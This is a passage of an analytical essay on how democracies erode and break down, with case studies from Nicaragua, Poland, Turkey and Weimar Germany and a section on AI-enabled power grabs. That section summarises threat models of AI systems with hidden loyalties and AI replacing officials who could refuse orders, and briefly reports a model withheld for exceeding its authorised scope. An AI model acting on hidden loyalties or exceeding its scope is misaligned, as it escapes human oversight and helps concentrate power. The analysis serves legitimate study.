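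On this reading, Ortega would have acted in 2021 because he feared a visible defeat, and erosion only made it easier. He had seen in the 2018 protests how many people wanted him gone. In 2016, when he faced no such movement, he made do with a court ruling and an electoral council, although he already controlled nearly as much of the state as he did in 2021.

The repression of 2018 may be a better candidate for the decisive step than the arrests of 2021. It depended on police and armed supporters who were willing to shoot and an army that did not stop them, which no law could have guaranteed. Anyone thinking of protesting against the arrests knew the danger, and this may explain the quiet that followed better than the judges' loyalty does. The timing also fits Scheppele's estimate, because open force came eleven years after Ortega took office.

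It is harder to say whether earlier erosion made that repression possible. The 2018 crackdown targeted protesters, who hold no office, so it did not remove an institution. Showing that erosion made it possible would require evidence that the police would have refused the same order in 2007, and that they later became willing to obey because Ortega controlled their promotions and budgets. Without that evidence, we can say only that he did not try such repression until a mass movement threatened him.

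The 2025 amendments are hard to fit into any account in which the seizure of power ends with one decisive act. Ortega was 79 and faced no effective check, yet he still changed the constitution. The creation of a co-presidency looks more like preparation for his succession than an attempt to remove an obstacle.

### Erosion without an executive in the lead

All of these accounts put a president or prime minister at the centre. Riedl and colleagues reply that in some countries democracy erodes without a dominant leader. They distinguish three paths that lead to a dominant executive: capturing the legislature, going around it with referendums, and grabbing powers. Elite collusion, their fourth path, may leave power spread among several people who protect one another from voters and prosecutors. Laebens likewise warns that legislators and judges can expand their own powers. In Peru since 2016,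 for instance, Congress has done much of the damage to other institutions while presidents have been weak.

Haggard and Kaufman date the start of Nicaragua's decline to 2005, before Ortega returned to office. His party and the Liberals together controlled the legislature at the time and were trying to take powers away from President Enrique Bolaños. An account that begins with Ortega's return would leave out the stage in which the two parties brought the court and the electoral council under their control, after which he needed only to push the Liberals out.

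Collusion does not always leave one person in control. In Guatemala a loose coalition of politicians, judges and business interests, mostly anxious to avoid corruption trials, barred the main opposition parties from the 2023 presidential race. Its members then ran against each other, and a little-known anti-corruption candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, won. Protests and foreign pressure defeated their attempts to overturn the result. In Indonesia the parties that shared office with President Joko Widodo refused to let him stay beyond two terms because each wanted its own chance at the presidency.

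Benin shows how much can depend on one ally's plans. After 2016 President Patrice Talon won over the legislature and the Constitutional Court, which allowed elections without real opposition in 2019 and 2021. After a key ally left the court to pursue other political ambitions, the court ordered the election commission to admit opposition parties to the 2023 vote, and they won a minority of the seats.

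In such countries, the difficulty of taking a last step depends partly on what the other partners would lose by it. They may help the executive weaken the courts and silence the press but still resist him when he threatens their own access to office. Ortega overcame this obstacle because his partners were divided and Alemán, who had a corruption conviction, needed the court's protection. By the time the Liberals had reason to regret the pact, the judges and election officials they had helped appoint could no longer stop him.

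## The view that erosion often fails and is reversed

Few elected leaders who have eroded a democracy in recent decades got as far as Ortega. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes 2026) counts 27 cases of erosion in 22 countries since 1999, and the leader built a consolidated autocracy only in Nicaragua and Venezuela. In 20 cases the leader left office without doing so, and 15 of the successors stopped the erosion or began to reverse it.

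Scholars who stress how often erosion fails and is reversed think that it is a poor predictor of breakdown. This record also suggests a different explanation for sudden seizures of power. A leader whose gradual methods are working can wait, so a leader who seizes power suddenly may be doing so because those methods are failing.

### Backsliding and breakdown from 1920 to 2019

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, estimated the yearly risk of breakdown for 235 spells of democracy. The best predictor was income per head, excluding income from oil and similar resources. For an average democracy of this century, their model gives a 60% chance of lasting twenty years at an income of $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. The 60% figure reflects a risk of only about 2.5% a year, compounded over twenty years.

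They looked at 2000 to 2019 to find out whether backsliding comes before breakdown. They counted a democracy as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell by a net 0.1 or more over some part of that period. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts, and are approximate because some counts are of countries and others of spells.

| | Broke down | Survived | Share that broke down |
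|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding | 8 | 22 | 27% |
| No backsliding | 20 | 75 | 21% |

Brownlee and Miao conclude that democracies usually recover from backsliding. But their comparison of countries that backslid with countries that did not probably understates the link between backsliding and democratic breakdown, because it ignores income. The backsliders whose democracies survived include Hungary, Poland and the United States, which by Brownlee and Miao's own findings were rich enough to face little risk of breakdown anyway. A fairer test would compare backsliders with countries of similar income that did not backslide.

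More than half of the twenty breakdowns without backsliding were takeovers by the sitting executive, a category that includes gradual takeovers as well as self-coups. A gradual takeover with no decline before it seems contradictory. Some declines may have gone unrecorded because they began in the courts, which the index does not score directly.

Brownlee and Miao explain democratic survival partly by party competition, which continues after a leader wins office. To rule indefinitely, he has to defeat both rival parties and former supporters who do not want him in power for life. Ecuador's Rafael Correa had term limits abolished in 2015, but according to Corrales and Stokes, his own party feared defeat and encouraged him not to run in 2017. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, then turned against him, and the country restored term limits in 2018.

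### Why the survival rates disagree

In *The Danger is Real*, one of several replies the *Journal of Democracy* published alongside the study, Mounk (2022) objected that Brownlee and Miao treat democracy as either present or absent. They had classed Brazil, Hungary, Poland and the United States as survivors while the danger there continued, so he attributed their optimism to the classification. Voters have since removed the governments of Brazil in 2022, Poland in 2023 and Hungary in 2026, but in the United States Donald Trump returned to office and V-Dem recorded a steep fall in democracy there in 2025.

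Hyde and Saunders, in *Follow the Leader* (2022), argued that leaders can seriously damage institutions without destroying them. Brownlee and Miao had used "tyrannophobia" to mean the fear that every overbearing leader is a future dictator. Ginsburg, in *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), thinks this fear is one reason democracies survive. If he is right, a low rate of breakdown does not show that erosion is harmless, because people fighting erosion help keep the rate low. In their rebuttal, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao noted that the respondents generally accepted that wealthy democracies are durable, and warned against chasing "authoritarian ghosts" while other democracies were in real danger.

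Scholars also disagree about how often democracies survive backsliding. *Questioning Backsliding* (Bermeo 2022) notes that 71% survive by Brownlee and Miao's count, but only 23% in a study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues whose data start in 1900. *Democracy in Trouble* gives 13%, or ten of 75 episodes since 1900.

Unfinished cases explain part of the gap. *Democracy in Trouble* leaves out seventeen episodes that were still under way at the end of 2022, while Brownlee and Miao count a democracy as surviving if it had not broken down by 2019. But counting all seventeen as survivors would raise the 13% only to 29%. The 75 episodes also include forty that lasted less than three years. Many of these were coups or suspensions of parliament, in which the "erosion" and the breakdown were the same event. Democracy survived in seven of the 35 longer episodes, which is still only 20%.

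Much of the remaining difference probably comes from where researchers draw the line between a damaged democracy and an autocracy, and from the different periods they study. The data behind *Democracy in Trouble* record a breakdown in Hungary in 2018. That date now looks too early as the point when the ruler escaped every check, because voters could still remove him eight years later.

### Expert scores against countable facts

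Most of these figures depend on scores that experts assign. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, challenged such scores using indicators that need less judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in prison. Averaged across the world, these indicators had changed little over the previous decade, while the expert-based scores had fallen. Little and Meng suggested that experts surrounded by news of democratic decline might have started scoring countries more harshly.

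V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen answered that the countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means and often require judgement too. They also reported little evidence that their experts had grown more pessimistic. The first point is strong, because a president who would have lost a fair election but narrowly wins an unfair one looks like any other narrow winner in a table of results. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng said they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement rather than settle how democracy had changed.

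If experts rate countries too harshly, erosion will look like a weaker predictor of democratic breakdown than it is, because some of the "backsliders" that survived never eroded much. Relying on countable facts could have the same effect. Researchers may miss the capture of a court until a term limit is removed, and the breakdown will then seem to have happened without earlier erosion.

### What oppositions and leaders get wrong

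In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk compare Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela and argue that whether democracy breaks down depends on the opposition's choices. They call an opposition moderate if it tries to block particular measures or win the next election, and radical if it tries to remove the leader by other means before his term ends. For example, a lawsuit against a decree is moderate, while a lawsuit to ban the governing party is radical.

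During the leader's first term, the opposition in all five countries was mostly moderate, because nobody knew how far he meant to go and the next election seemed winnable. After a second defeat, oppositions in Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela found it harder to accept waiting several more years and became radical. In Turkey, the chief prosecutor asked the constitutional court in 2008 to ban the governing party, and the court narrowly declined. Two years later, the party won a referendum on constitutional changes that gave it control over the judiciary. Many liberals voted for the changes because they thought the courts had overstepped. In Thailand, the opposition boycotted an election and appealed to the army, which took power.

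Ecuador's opposition mostly avoided this. When protesters in 2015 chanted for Correa to go, Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil, who had led several marches, told them they would have to vote him out.

Cleary and Öztürk's explanation is plausible, but five cases cannot rule out the possibility that oppositions turn radical where the leader is most dangerous. Ecuador's economic boom also ended in 2014, which would have hurt Correa whatever his opponents did. Bolivia is even harder to classify. Its opposition spent years working through elections and courts and won a referendum in 2016 that kept term limits. The constitutional court let President Evo Morales run again anyway, and after a disputed election in 2019 the army suggested that he resign. In 2020, Cleary and Öztürk doubted that Bolivia's institutions would recover soon. That October, Morales's party won a new election and took office.

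*Democracy in Trouble* puts more weight on leaders' mistakes. It matches each surviving democracy with one that broke down, based on starting year and score, pairing South Korea and Slovenia with Hungary, and Ecuador with Turkey. The leaders who failed overestimated their popularity and underestimated the remaining checks, usually after corruption or economic trouble had led to protests. Corrales likewise calls corruption the opposition's most powerful campaign issue. The leaders who succeeded tended to blame minorities or other enemies for their failures.

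A leader who loses office has, almost by definition, miscalculated somewhere, so to show that mistakes decide the outcome, a researcher would have to identify them before knowing who won. Leaders who lose can also return. In Slovenia, Janez Janša lost power, came back eight years later and resumed where he had left off.

### Unfair elections and Poland's change of government

Six of the leaders in Corrales and Stokes's list lost elections, and six more reached the end of their permitted terms. Leaders who erode democracy usually keep holding elections, however unfair, and Corrales says in *Prof. Corrales*, an interview by Gultasli, that scholars have not settled why. He thinks such leaders mainly try to persuade their opponents that voting is pointless. Oppositions win, in his view, when they bring out new voters and unite behind fewer candidates. Turnout surged in all six defeats, but we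 can't tell how much that mattered without also knowing how often turnout rose and the leader won.

In Poland the Law and Justice party won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. It kept three lawfully elected judges off the Constitutional Tribunal and seated its own choices. It later let parliament pick the judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges. However, it never had the votes to amend the constitution, and it lost its Senate majority in 2019.

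In Poland's October 2023 election, turnout reached 74%, against 62% four years earlier. Law and Justice came first with 35% of the vote, but three opposition groups together won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. They had run separate lists, which does less harm under proportional representation than Corrales's advice would suggest. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the outgoing government, delayed the change by some weeks by giving its prime minister the first chance to form a cabinet. Donald Tusk took office in December. Law and Justice had controlled the constitutional court for years, but it left office without trying to use the court to annul the result.

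Undoing Law and Justice's changes to the courts has been much harder. Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. In 2024 President Duda referred bills to reform the council and the tribunal to the tribunal, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party backed, won the presidency in 2025, so the coalition still faced an opposing president who could veto its bills. More than two thousand judges nominated by the disputed council were in post, and lawyers still disagreed about whether their rulings were valid. Some of the change depends on judges' terms expiring. Tribunal judges serve nine years, and the first of the party's appointees left in December 2024.

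Poland therefore counts as a reversal for elections but only partly for courts. If Law and Justice returns to government after the election due in 2027, it will not have to start from where it did in 2015. A failed attempt at erosion may still make a second attempt easier.

### Resistance, and leaders who strike when they are losing

On the view that erosion often fails, the loss of a check can create opponents, whereas the cost argument implies that each loss makes the leader safer. In Poland, the packed tribunal banned abortion in nearly all cases in October 2020, which set off some of the largest protests since the end of communism. Turnout among women and young people rose sharply in the 2023 election. Capturing the court gave Law and Justice a ruling that many of its supporters wanted, but probably contributed to its defeat in that election.

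India in 1975 fits the second pattern. On 12 June a court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. Thirteen days later her government declared an emergency. It jailed opposition leaders, censored the press and postponed the next election. She called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost her own seat.

Erosion still seems to have mattered in India. In 1973 Gandhi passed over three senior judges to appoint a chief justice she preferred, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that people detained under the emergency could not challenge their detention. The judgment against her explains why she acted when she did, but her earlier interference with the Supreme Court may help explain why it did not stop her.

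In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro lost the election of October 2022 after spending years attacking the voting system. The Supreme Court, which he had never brought under his control, convicted him in 2025 of plotting a coup to stay in power. He had a strong motive to seize power, but most of the people who could refuse to help him were still in their posts.

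## The views on what AI changes

Bolsonaro needed generals, judges and officials to help him stay in office, and too many of them were still free to refuse. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what would change if software could do much of their work. Some expect AI to shorten the years of erosion a ruler needs before taking full power. Others think it could let a handful of people take power without any erosion first. Sceptics reply that governments adopt new technology slowly, and that judges, journalists and opposition parties will use AI too.

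Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar hold both of the more alarming views, which they set out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Most of the report is about coups, but in one part they explain how AI could help an elected leader remove checks from inside the political system.

### Cheap labour for a leader in office

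Governments often use their legal powers only in part because they lack the staff to apply them everywhere. Forethought argues that cheap AI labour would let a leader erode democratic checks by using those powers in full, watching more of the population, and enforcing the law selectively against opponents.

Suppose a country has 50,000 charities, associations and small newspapers, and half of them have some fault in their accounts or registration. If 100 inspectors each check 100 files a year, they cover a fifth of the files. Software that reads every file would give the government a list of 25,000 organisations it could lawfully fine or close. The government could then act against the 300 on the list that criticise it, and truthfully say that it checked everyone.

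But a government that already knows which 300 organisations it dislikes needs only three inspectors to go through their files. Without AI, Ortega detained seven people who hoped to run for president. Cheap AI labour would make the most difference against opponents who are numerous and little known, such as people who lend a van to a protest or give small sums to an opposition party. Judges would still hear each contested fine, and independent courts could throw out cases that follow a political pattern, so this use of AI would probably help a ruler most after he has captured the courts.

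Selective enforcement could also frighten the officials who check the government's power. In Grillo and colleagues' model, a judge keeps quiet if opposing a change would hurt her more than she expects it to help her. A government that could search every judge's tax records for mistakes might increase that harm enough to silence her.

Forethought also expects leaders to replace employees with AI. Civil servants can carry out an order slowly, refuse it or tell a journalist about it, but an AI system loyal to the head of state would do none of these. Forethought worries most about this happening in institutions that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and orders them to prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Officials resign and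 the press protests, but judges under pressure from the president let the plan go ahead.

A leader with exclusive access to a large and highly skilled AI workforce might also get better advice on how to plan election campaigns, form alliances, find legal loopholes and remove checks in an order that lets him deny any larger purpose. Another of Forethought's scenarios follows the compound path closely. A head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins by landslides, and he takes selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can still stop him.

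Rulers have probably not been short of legal ideas, since they already copy one another's, as Scheppele showed. Poland's Law and Justice party lacked the votes to amend the constitution, and better legal advice would not have changed that. Landslide election wins therefore matter more to the scenario than legal loopholes do, and they depend on AI being much better than human campaigners at winning votes.

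The last part of the argument applies to AI what political scientists call the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil or minerals tend to answer less to their citizens than governments that live on taxes. If a few AI companies came to provide most of a state's revenue, its leaders would have less economic reason to care whether ordinary people prospered, and citizens would have less power to resist. This fits Brownlee and Miao's finding that income per head predicts democratic survival best when it excludes oil. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a windfall may do less harm where democracy is already established.

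### Power without many supporters

A coup normally requires many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar said that this need for willing helpers "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be", a limit she expects AI to remove.

Forethought applies the idea to the whole state. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them, including soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. A ruler with such a workforce could ignore a hostile court instead of packing it, because the AI systems carrying out orders would not side with the court. Someone outside government could also seize power. For example, the head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later buys. Such a seizure would not follow years of court packing,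 so scores of democratic erosion would give no warning.

Hadshar also described to Qureshi a future without a coup. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased systems run by large technology companies. Few people have jobs, and voters pick whoever offers the best payments from the state. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. The checks still exist, but they no longer affect the decisions that matter. This scenario goes further than Haggard and Kaufman's view that no last step is needed, because it doesn't require an executive who wants to weaken the courts.

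Much of this rests on a claim about where citizens' power comes from. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, traces that power to industrialisation, when workers gathered in cities could strike and states came to depend on mass taxation and mass armies. AI could let governments do without these workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The essay acknowledges that autonomous forces would still need maintenance, supplies and organisation. The people who provide these could also refuse, though there might be fewer of them.

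William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research far more than it speeds up human deliberation or institutions with fixed schedules (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). This would leave legislatures and courts less time to respond to each new development.

A ruler with AI might still need to erode democratic checks gradually. A government cannot replace its officials and soldiers overnight. It has to fund and buy the AI systems and win arguments about whose orders they follow, and each step gives a legislature or a court a chance to object. Forethought itself suggests that a head of state might first use AI to remove checks on his power and only then get the military systems he wants. That would still be erosion, with the ruler replacing staff as well as judges to weaken checks.

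### Slow adoption and rival users

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call their position AI as Normal Technology. They think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their view, its benefits and risks come when organisations deploy it, not when a company develops it, and deployment depends on products, habits, laws and institutions that change slowly. They expect technical progress to continue, but think even rapid progress, including AI that improves itself, would not remove these limits. They cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

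On this view, a leader eroding democratic checks would still have to get his plans through ministries, courts and elections, even with a brilliant AI adviser. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi make a related criticism of writers who imagine that advanced AI would simply dissolve human institutions.

Elections are the best evidence for the sceptics so far. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that the AI manipulation of elections many people had thought imminent had "not materialized". Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, judged that AI-generated content had been "more or less irrelevant so far", because democracies faced threats from so many other directions. They add that changing people's votes is very hard, and that when one side gains from a new campaign tool, the other side adopts it by the next election. But they also say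 that isolating any one cause of an election result is extremely hard, so a small effect of AI could have gone unnoticed.

Rival parties can copy each other's campaign methods, but not a police database or a tax inspectorate, which only the government has. If AI mainly improves persuasion, rivals may soon catch up, but if it mainly improves enforcement, the advantage stays with whoever is in office.

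AI can also help people defend democracy. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that describes tools for checking facts, summarising what citizens tell officials, and putting official documents into plainer language. Most of these tools are meant to help people take part in decisions rather than to restrain a ruler. Forethought's recommendations for restraining rulers include giving the legislature and independent auditors access to strong AI and logging how people use the most capable systems. A parliamentary committee with ten staff could then use AI to read every contract that a ministry signs.

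Oversight has seldom failed because too few people were available to read documents. A legislature friendly to the leader will not investigate his contracts, even if AI can read them quickly. AI seems most useful for oversight where an independent body, such as an audit office or an opposition-led committee, can still demand documents.

### What governments already do with AI

Governments were using AI to watch people well before today's systems existed. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 count by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. That count includes ordinary policing, so it does not show how many governments used AI surveillance against their opponents.

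Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six systems in detail in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, relying mainly on evidence they gathered in July and August 2025.

| System | Where | Purpose | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Police often gave vague reasons for searches |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Officers had wide discretion over what use was proportionate |
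| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Choosing military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying "security threats" | It combined police, medical and utility data on Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to find protesters |

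Sfera comes closest to the selective enforcement that Forethought describes. The city introduced it to make paying for the metro easier, but by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to reports that Sania and colleagues collected. Former protesters also reported arrests shortly before public holidays, when no protest had started. But Russia had lost most of its democratic checks years earlier, so this is a case of a ruler using AI to keep power rather than gain it.

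Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities in the United States, and many belong to businesses and neighbourhood associations. Informal data-sharing agreements have let federal agencies get around state laws that limit access to the data. No single official controls the network, so none can be held responsible for it. In Amsterdam, a check did work when the city dropped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias.

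Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can serve authoritarian ends without being very capable. In Xinjiang the cameras were sophisticated, but simple rules decided whom to detain. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on deployment, but it is not reassuring, because a government does not have to wait for better models. The six cases cannot show how common such uses are, because the researchers chose systems with enough public documentation and left the features that might prevent abuse for later work. None of the six cases involved an elected leader using AI to take over a court, a legislature or an election commission, which remains a forecast.

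An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) reported that only 8% of American election administrators used AI tools for tasks such as translating ballots. Meanwhile, activists in Georgia used a system called Eagle AI to produce voter challenges in bulk and press officials to remove people from the rolls. Forethought expects governments to use existing legal powers on a scale that previously took too much work, and these activists did so as private citizens.

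A pilot index tries to measure how exposed 27 countries are to democratic erosion that AI makes worse. It combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the general health of democracy. Denmark ranked as the least exposed, with a score of 86.2, and China as the most exposed, with 28.6. Polarization was the weakest area for every country in the top two thirds of the ranking. Since three quarters of the indicators concern democracy in general, the ranking probably repeats much of what older indices show. The index also leaves out AI inside the executive branch, the part of the problem Forethought stresses most.

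### How far the systems of late 2026 meet the assumptions

Forethought's argument assumed AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic planning, public administration and weapons design. It also assumed robots that could fully replace soldiers. Forethought said in April 2025 that no existing system came near these capabilities.

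Some of the gap has closed since then. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full version. OpenAI has good safety reasons for this limit, but it is also the kind of restricted access Forethought expected. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

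That last result bears on one of the sceptics' few testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The finding weakens this prediction but does not refute it, because giving money to a cause is not necessarily against one's interests and is not the same as changing a vote. The two made a similar prediction about forecasting elections and other political events, which is relevant to whether an AI strategist could deliver landslides.

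Other assumptions remain unmet. No government has replaced its army or civil service with AI, and no single person has exclusive use of the best models, since several competing companies sell them. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents carried out. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A ruler planning to seize power would also have reason to distrust such a system. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI had stopped improving at its level of late 2025, she would not have been very concerned about extreme concentration of power.

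### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about why erosion takes years. Cheap AI labour will speed rulers up if they are short of inspectors, lawyers and planners, but it will do much less if they are waiting for judges to retire or for a two-thirds majority. In Nicaragua and Poland the delays came mostly from votes and terms of office, which supports those who doubt AI will speed up erosion much, though neither government was trying to monitor thousands of minor opponents.

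It also matters whether governments use AI to assist officials or to replace them, because an official assisted by AI can still refuse an order. But the analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target still had their jobs, so people can stop acting as a check long before machines replace them. To find out whether this check is weakening, researchers would have to track how often officials overrule the systems they work with, as well as how many officials remain.

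The views also differ on who will have access to AI. Those who fear a leader with a superhuman AI strategist assume that his opponents will have nothing comparable, while sceptics assume that new tools will spread. So far, general-purpose models have spread widely, but governments have kept police data to themselves.

The hardest question is whose instructions an AI system follows when an order may be unlawful. Forethought wants developers to train systems to obey the law, and such a system might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than an official who fears losing his pension. But Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what the system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. If a ruler has already packed the highest court, a system that follows that court's interpretation of the law would end up following the ruler's instructions. Law-abiding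 AI could therefore make capturing a court more valuable to a ruler, because judges loyal to him would determine how every AI system in the government behaves.

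## Germany from rule by decree in 1930 to the Enabling Act of 1933

Between 1930 and 1932 no German chancellor packed a court or took away any formal power of the Reichstag, the national parliament. Its deputies could still reject bills, vote out the chancellor and annul emergency decrees by a simple majority. Yet in 1932 they passed only five laws. The parliament's decline spans the first two of Bracher's three phases and resulted partly from the combined effect of two of the president's powers.

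### Two articles of the constitution

Article 48 let the president take whatever measures he needed to restore order when public security was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and the freedoms of expression and assembly. In practice, presidents also used it to issue decrees with the force of law on taxes and wages. As a check, the article required the president to inform the Reichstag at once and withdraw any measure if a majority demanded it.

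Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason. An election had to follow within sixty days, and the new deputies had to meet within thirty days after that. So if the Reichstag annulled a decree, the president could dissolve the chamber, reissue the decree and keep it in force for up to three months before the new Reichstag could vote on it.

German governments had used emergency decrees before 1930. Morsey (2010), in the document collection *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 between 1919 and 1923. In the same years the Reichstag passed six enabling acts, which let the government make rules without it for a limited time. Many of these measures dealt with uprisings and inflation. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, gave his emergency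 powers back after a short period each time.

### The test case of July 1930

Heinrich Brüning of the Centre Party, which represented Catholics, became chancellor in March 1930 without a majority. On 16 July the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against his bill to cover the budget deficit, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*. President Paul von Hindenburg put a modified version into force by decree under Article 48. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree, on a motion from the Social Democrats, the largest party. Brüning had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag immediately, and on 26 July Hindenburg issued another version of the decree. The new Reichstag first met on 13 October, so this decree was in force for eleven weeks before deputies could vote on it.

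It was doubtful that a budget dispute endangered public security. That month, Time's *GERMANY* reported that Hindenburg had used Article 48 only seven times before, always with the Reichstag's consent.

The early election of September 1930 probably did more harm to the republic than the decree did. The Reichstag elected in 1928 had twelve Nazi deputies and could have sat until 1932. If eight deputies had voted the other way on 18 July, the decree would have stood and there would have been no reason to dissolve the Reichstag. Instead Germany voted while unemployment was rising, and the Nazis won 107 seats.

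It also changed how the Social Democrats used their votes. Brüning still had no majority, and on 1 December Hindenburg signed a new set of decrees for him. Wanganui Chronicle's *Crisis in Germany* (1930), a newspaper article from that week, reported that Brüning was relying on the other parties' fear of the Nazis. His judgment proved correct on 6 December, when the Social Democrats voted against annulling the decrees because annulment could have brought another dissolution, as Weimarer Republik's *December 1930* explains. They had, however, negotiated some relief for the unemployed, so parliament still had some influence on the decrees' contents.

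Their choice closely fits the cost argument, since the right to annul was intact but had become too dangerous to use.

| Year | Emergency decrees | Reichstag laws | Sitting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 42 | 34 | 42 |
| 1932 | 60 | 5 | 13 |

The numbers of laws, and the numbers of decrees in 1931 and 1932, come from the legal scholar Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*. The other figures are the ones historians usually quote, and some counts differ by a few. For comparison, the numbering in the official index to the Reichstag's minutes, which the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek has put online, implies 92 sittings in 1929, before the crisis. The index also shows that the Reichstag adjourned on 26 March 1931 and did not meet again until 13 October.

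Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, sought to dissolve the Reichstag before it could defeat him. When the Communists moved to annul his latest decrees on 12 September 1932, Papen put a dissolution order on the desk of the Reichstag's president, the Nazi Hermann Göring. The order cited the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of a decree. Göring let the deputies vote anyway, and they went against Papen by 512 to 42, but the government treated the vote as void.

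The makeup of parliament, as well as the use of decrees, contributed to the decline in lawmaking. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats. They could agree to annul a decree but would never have governed together, and no coalition without the Nazis had a majority. Even a president who respected parliament would have struggled to find a chancellor who could pass laws.

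### The takeover of Prussia

The state of Prussia had about three fifths of Germany's population and its own large police force. Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led its government for most of the republic's life. He lost his majority in April 1932 but stayed on as caretaker because no other party could form a government. On 20 July, after deadly street fighting, Hindenburg used Article 48 to make Papen commissioner for Prussia, and Papen removed Braun and his ministers. The ministers went to court rather than order the police to resist, and the trade unions did not call a general strike.

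The ruling, on 25 October, left Papen's commissioners in control of Prussia's administration and police, but Braun's government kept the right to instruct Prussia's delegates in the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. Braun's delegates were therefore still there when Hitler first visited the Reichsrat as chancellor on 2 February 1933. Four days later Hindenburg signed a decree that gave Papen control over Prussia's votes as well. According to Schneider, only Bavaria and Baden protested in the Reichsrat. The deposed ministers sued again, but nobody pursued the case after they resigned in late March.

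So the court's ruling protected what was left of the Prussian government for little more than three months. Control of the police mattered more. When Göring took charge of the Prussian interior ministry in Hitler's cabinet, he gained a police force that Papen had already taken from the Social Democrats. Papen had wanted the police for his own government, but of everything that happened before 1933, his takeover of the force most clearly made the Nazis' later steps easier.

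### January 1933

Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932, and talks about it failed again in November. Hitler already wanted an enabling act and expected to get the Reichstag to pass one by negotiating with the other parties. In the November election the Nazi vote fell from 37% to 33%, and more losses followed in state and local elections. Hindenburg appointed General Kurt von Schleicher chancellor instead of Hitler.

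The Yale historian Henry Ashby Turner reconstructed the following weeks in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996). According to a Publishers Weekly review, he found that intrigue, not "impersonal forces", brought Hitler to office. Papen wanted revenge on Schleicher, who had helped push him out, and thought he could control the Nazis in a coalition. He used his friendship with Hindenburg to overcome the president's dislike of Hitler. According to a HistoryNet article, Schleicher, who knew he was finished and feared that Papen might replace him, then supported Hitler too.

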